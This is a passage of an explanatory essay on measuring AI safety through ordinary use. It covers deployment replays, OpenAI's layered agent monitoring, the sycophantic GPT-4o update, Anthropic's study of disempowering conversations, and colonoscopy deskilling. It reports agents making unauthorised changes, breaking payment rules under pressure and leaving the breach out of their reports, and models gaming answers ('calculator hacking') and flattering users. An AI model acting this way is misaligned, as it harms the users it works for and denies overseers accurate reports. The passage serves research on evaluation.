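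Sheahan and Carroll also tried the method on other companies' models. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared their ranking of the models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating artificial situations that test for deception, helping with misuse and other serious problems. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

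This agreement suggests that ordinary conversations do not always reveal what a deliberate search misses. For ranking models alone, Petri's artificial situations gave nearly the same answer. The two methods may agree because models that behave well in everyday chats also resist serious misbehaviour. Or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, common faults such as overconfidence may determine much of both scores, in which case neither ranking measures the most serious dangers very well. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured other OpenAI models. Repeating the analysis with OpenAI's o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 could share the same bias.

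### Problems that users and monitors revealed

Real conversations, unlike replayed ones, include the user's response to what the model did. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used these responses to look for unexpected problems. Without a list of faults to look for, AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood had worsened, then considered whether anything the model had done might have caused it.

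One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but it was unclear whether they wanted to clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which they meant or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. A person reading only the request and the code could easily have thought the answer reasonable. In another conversation, a user felt an earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake, then repeatedly insisted there was no evidence of a recent one near the user.

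Some of the problems were visible only over several replies. ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, when it could have taken the next step. Any one of those questions would have been harmless, so a method that grades a single reply could miss the pattern.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This helps reviewers decide where to look, but most violations may still be in other conversations. If the user's mood worsened in 5 percent of conversations, for example, and violations were twice as common there, those conversations would contain only about a tenth of all violations. Calculator hacking would mostly occur in the other conversations, since users rarely get upset when the answer is correct.

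Reviewing conversations with unhappy users can also reveal problems that mainly affect someone else. One user wanted help making a girl cry, and ChatGPT gave increasingly forceful advice. The judges examined the conversation because the user was becoming anxious, although the girl was most at risk. This method would probably have missed the conversation if the user had been pleased with the advice.

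Developers can also monitor agents while they work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes several layers of monitoring for agents used inside the company. Probes examine the model's internal activity, and another model reviews what the agent does. Suspicious cases can go to an investigative agent and further automated investigation, and people respond to the findings. The monitoring is meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse, which a forecast made before release cannot do. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic.

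SecurityBrief New Zealand quotes OpenAI as saying that an earlier version of this monitoring found cases that "likely would have gone unnoticed" and led to changes in safeguards and in the model's instructions. OpenAI also said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the system missed in open-ended real use. The cases found therefore show that monitoring is worth having, but their number is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave.

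In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, Dean W. Ball of OpenAI says the company also found problems with an unreleased model its staff were using. Another employee says OpenAI took a popular system down for further testing, even though this slowed internal work. Internal use is a sensible step before release because staff use the model for real work and the company can still withdraw it without affecting customers.

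Examining real use can also show that a model behaves better than tests suggest. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models did worse in agent safety tests than in comparable real situations.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers monitoring and deployment simulation as well as fixed tests and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short. Replays and monitoring are more likely than fixed tests to find unexpected faults such as calculator hacking.

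### From counting failures to explaining success

These results give some support to Hollnagel's advice to look at everyday work, because calculator hacking was part of service that appeared successful. But OpenAI's researchers examine ordinary conversations to find and count failures, so by his definitions their work is still Safety-I, although with a much better sample than a collection of accident reports.

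Before the new model replies, deployment simulation discards everything the user did after the chosen message, including some of the evidence that Hollnagel would want. The user may have noticed a mistake, supplied a missing figure or asked a colleague, and any of these could explain why the work turned out well.

Developers could also take a random sample of conversations that ended well from the same records and have an AI identify what the user contributed, such as a correction or a request for sources. They could then interview some of the users about what happened outside the chat. Anthropic's study of coding sessions comes closer to this than deployment simulation does, because it connected success with how well users understood the task, but Anthropic did not ask users how they had checked the code.

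*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a project that would observe people more directly. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to recruit large panels of people to use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. Its software would record whether they used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overruled it and whether they went back to their old way of working. The panel members would also describe how they adapted the AI's answers, worked around its faults or gave up.

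FRAME would run the same tasks as scripted conversations with no person taking part. Comparing these with the panels' conversations could show how people affect the results. Suppose a transport company wants to know whether AI could reroute deliveries and notify customers on its own. If the panels do much better than the scripts, the company could examine what the panel members corrected and keep a dispatcher for those steps. If the panels do worse, people may be misunderstanding the AI's answers or wasting time on it.

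The white paper presents a design and no results. FRAME's studies would also be evaluations, because the researchers choose the tasks and the participants know they are being studied. To protect people and confidential information, FRAME would use invented scenarios instead of an organisation's own records. A nurse on one of its panels might describe how she usually copes with an incomplete prescription, but she would not have six other patients waiting or need to hide a workaround from her manager.

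Schwartz and Waters also cite a field study of people using generative AI at work, which found that AI added work instead of freeing up time. Employees juggled several AI tasks at once and took on work beyond their usual jobs, and their days became more intense and fragmented. Someone who replayed their conversations could find nothing wrong with any of the AI's answers and still miss all of this. The study comes closer to what Hollnagel recommends, because the researchers looked at how people actually got their work done. It shows the burden AI placed on employees more clearly than it explains why their work succeeded. A manager who wanted that explanation would still have to find out which mistakes the employees were catching, and how.

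## Whether routine success can hide a growing danger

A long run of uneventful use could increase the danger in two ways. Employees who catch an AI system's mistakes make it look more reliable than it is, and they may stop checking as a result. People may also make a small departure from procedure, see nothing bad follow, and repeat it until it becomes the normal way of working.

### Checking less as trust grows

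Suppose the online shop's engineer reviews 1,000 of the coding agent's changes in its first year and another 1,000 in its second. Between the two years, the shop switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes. The engineer has had little trouble, so she starts reading the changes less carefully.

| Per 1,000 changes | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the agent makes | 20 | 10 |
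| Share the engineer catches | 90% | 40% |
| Mistakes she sees | 18 | 4 |
| Mistakes that get through | 2 | 6 |

The agent has improved, yet three times as many mistakes reach the database. The engineer cannot tell this from her own experience. She sees 4 mistakes instead of 18, so the agent seems more than four times as reliable, when it is only twice as reliable. If she decides how carefully to read based on how many mistakes she has noticed, then each time she checks less, she misses some of the evidence that she should check more.

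It would be reasonable for her to relax a little. If *e* is the share of changes that contain a mistake and *c* is the share of mistakes she catches, then

**share of changes with an undetected mistake = *e* × (1 − *c*)**

When *e* halves, 1 − *c* can double without making the result worse, so her catch rate could fall from 90 to 80 percent. It could fall even if she is as careful as before, because a better model may stop making the obvious mistakes first, leaving those that are harder to spot.

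The evidence on whether AI users behave like this engineer is mixed. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than newcomers do, but they also interrupt it more often. Chen and Stratton found that code reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, whereas growing complacency would make them shorter.

### Departures that become normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew of this risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated why nobody had acted on it and called part of the answer the "normalization of deviance". Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but each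 time a shuttle came back safely, it became easier to treat the damage as acceptable.

Before the Challenger disaster, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk as high as one in eight per flight.

Records of the earlier flights contained a warning that O-ring damage was more common in colder weather. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, managers compared launch temperatures on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, but only for flights with O-ring damage. These had launched in both warm and cool weather, so the managers saw no pattern. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights launched at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all four launched at 63°F (17°C) or colder. *Challenger* launched in much colder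 weather than any of them.

This accident supports Leveson's warning that a record without accidents breeds overconfidence. A damaged seal was a hazard even when the flight ended safely, and engineers should have redesigned the joint. Hollnagel can answer that the missing evidence came from the flights on which nothing had gone wrong. Both are right, so the accident is not evidence for one view over the other. Counting the safe flights was misleading, but engineers would have seen the danger if they had compared those flights with the ones on which something had gone wrong.

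Kroll and colleagues argue that the preconditions of such disasters, including constant rush and a culture of "no bad news", are common in the information technology industry. They draw mainly on accidents in other industries, so their argument gives AI developers a reason to look in their own work for departures from proper practice that have come to seem normal, but it does not show how common these are.

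### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

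OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because users seemed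 to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the company had just trained the model to earn.

OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, gave more weight to expert testers' judgement, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI did not publish the test scores or estimate how many people the update had harmed.

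The two views do differ on this case. Hollnagel and his co-authors hold that safety increases with the number of acceptable outcomes, and a company that judged outcomes by users' approval would have concluded that the update was an improvement. Leveson would have started from a possible loss, such as a person in crisis acting on bad advice, and asked what prevented the model from encouraging it. Hollnagel can fairly reply that counting thumbs-up ratings is not the same as studying how a conversation goes well. The best warning before the launch came from people who had spent a long time simply talking to the model. The case is therefore evidence against measuring safety by success, but not against studying ordinary use closely.

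### Conversations that could mislead satisfied users

Users' approval was also a poor guide in a much larger study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often an AI model might disempower the person using it. They define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not true to their own values, or act against those values.

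A conversation seldom reveals what a person's values are or what they did afterwards, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In one severe pattern, Claude told users they were right to believe in elaborate plots against them. In another, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, appeared to send them unchanged, and came back for the next message.

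To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that people had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the table below, the first column of figures comes from the main sample, as rounded by Anthropic, and the ratings come from the rated sample.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where the distortion seemed to have happened |
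|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The low ratings in the last column are unsurprising, because expressed regret was one of the signs that a distortion had happened. The result for beliefs is more revealing, because people who had accepted a false story still rated the conversation highly, even though some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. As with calculator hacking, these users were satisfied and so had no reason to complain.

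Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. The overall rate also hides large differences between topics. Roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations.

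The researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, had Claude write up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose the best. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked without the model. Training on such a model's preferences would therefore probably not remove the problem, at least in conversations like these.

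It is harder to say whether the danger is growing. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the topics where it was already most common. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will click thumbs-down over a wrong answer, so troubling personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones.

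The exact rates are also uncertain. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but one level separates moderate from severe. The researchers could not follow users across conversations, so they probably missed many people who later regretted their actions.

The study fits both Hollnagel's view and Leveson's. Disempowerment potential is very close to what Leveson calls a hazard, and the researchers named the harms before they looked for them. But they found them by examining everyday conversations, including many that had pleased the user, which is where Hollnagel tells people to look. His usual technique of interviewing people would have worked less well, because users asked how Claude had helped them might have said that it helped them see the truth.

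### Successful runs that broke a rule

A tester can inspect the steps an AI agent took as well as the result. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, it has done what the user wanted but also something nobody authorised. A program replays every change the agent made and checks each one against a list of permitted changes.

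Eleven models reached the goal in 89.2 percent of 2,211 runs, and 12.8 percent of these successful runs included an unauthorised change. That share falls to 4.1 percent without the tasks whose requests were deliberately ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when two of her messages fit the description. The right response was to ask for clarification, so these tasks had no goal to reach and the program counted every run of them as a success.

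DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each reached the goal in roughly 88 percent of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent. A company that compared only completed tasks would have no reason to prefer either. Requiring confirmation before changes cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but it also lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points, so a manager who looked only at completion would think the safer arrangement was worse.

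Other studies report much higher rates of rule-breaking. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models as customer service agents for an airline and an online retailer. GPT-5 judged each successful run on six points, including whether the agent had followed company policy, described that policy correctly, and done what it told the customer it had done. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had earned a perfect score on a similar benchmark.

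| Work | What counted as breaking a rule | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Email, calendars and tickets, 11 models | Any change the user had not authorised | 12.8% (4.1% without ambiguous requests) |
| Airline and retail service, three models | Any failure on the six points | 27–78%, depending on the model |
| Customer service, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Any departure from the required procedure | 83% |

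The shares depend heavily on what each study counted as a rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same message in 128 of 140 runs. The instructions forbade this, but it would rarely matter to a customer. The violations that Cao and colleagues found were often more serious, such as invented prices and confirmation numbers. The researchers read all 131 airline cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on about 95 percent. Counting the violations changed the ranking. Mistral Large 3 completed 68 percent of the retailer's tasks, compared with 61 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, but it completed only 16 percent without a violation, compared with 27 percent for Kimi.

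An automatic rule-checker can also be wrong. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a program to enforce written security policies on a small model and found that most successful runs were already free of violations. Of the 71 successful runs the program flagged, 26 contained a change the user had requested.

### When finishing the job means breaking the rule

A company may have good reasons for a rule that stops an agent from finishing its work. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can complete its task only by breaking a rule. In one kind of scenario, a user asks for a payment and leaves. The finance procedure requires two signatures, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The tool may offer an emergency option that skips the check, but the conditions for using it are not met. A careful agent does what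 the rules allow, then stops and reports back.

The researchers tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They varied where the agent learned of the rule and whether it was under pressure to continue. The pressure was instructions to finish the task, plus up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
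|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In a sample of such violations, 89 percent of the agents had written the rule in their reasoning before they broke it. The agents often did not disclose the violation in their final reports, so a user who came back to a completed payment might never learn that a signature was missing.

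These scenarios show how breaking a rule could become normal practice. Violation rates for document rules under pressure ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. A manager who chose between these models by the number of payments completed would probably pick the one that broke more rules, and after a few months without a fraud, the emergency option might seem like the ordinary way to pay a supplier. The scenarios didn't test whether this happens, since each run started afresh. They were also designed to find failures, so they cannot show how often agents break rules in everyday work.

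Hollnagel and Leveson would disagree most clearly about cases like these. Leveson would say that an agent that pays without the second signature has bypassed a control, even though the supplier was genuine. Hollnagel expects work to depart from the written procedure, and would ask what the departure achieves before condemning it. His view is more persuasive for the customer service agent that wrote a message and used a tool at the same time, and hers is more persuasive for the payment. Counting broken rules treats the two cases alike. To tell them apart, a company has to know which of its rules control a hazard, and Leveson's method is designed to identify them.

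### Whether doctors lose skill

Even if an AI system works well every day, the people who use it may become worse at working without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen, and across 20 randomised trials it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by about 8 percentage points.

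Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The same 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

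The software may not be the only cause. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes them more likely. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the researchers did not randomly assign clinics to adopt the software, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the season, other changes over time or a different mix of patients could explain the result. The clinics did not record why more than a third of the patients had come. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

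A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The team counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

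| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not part of this comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. Their overall rate of finding polyps was higher in the last phase than in the first, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), which raised the group's overall rate.

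The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier level (0.76 to 1.12). A moderate decline would fit both results. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without the software, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it.

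Two other publications are more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with the software did better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the results of another study "a reassuring signal". Overall, the research makes a loss of skill plausible but far from established, and any loss may depend on how experienced doctors are when they start using AI.

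If the Polish result is right, Leveson can cite it as a case in which daily success weakened a safeguard. A clinic that relies on its doctors when the software fails assumes they still have the skill to work without it, and it should check that assumption regularly. Hollnagel can point out that the researchers found the decline in the records of ordinary examinations, most of which had seemed to go well. The case fits both views, but interviews alone would not have revealed the problem, because doctors do not know about the adenomas they miss. A clinic could find it by switching the software off on randomly chosen days and comparing the results over time, if the expected loss to patients on those days is small enough to justify the test.
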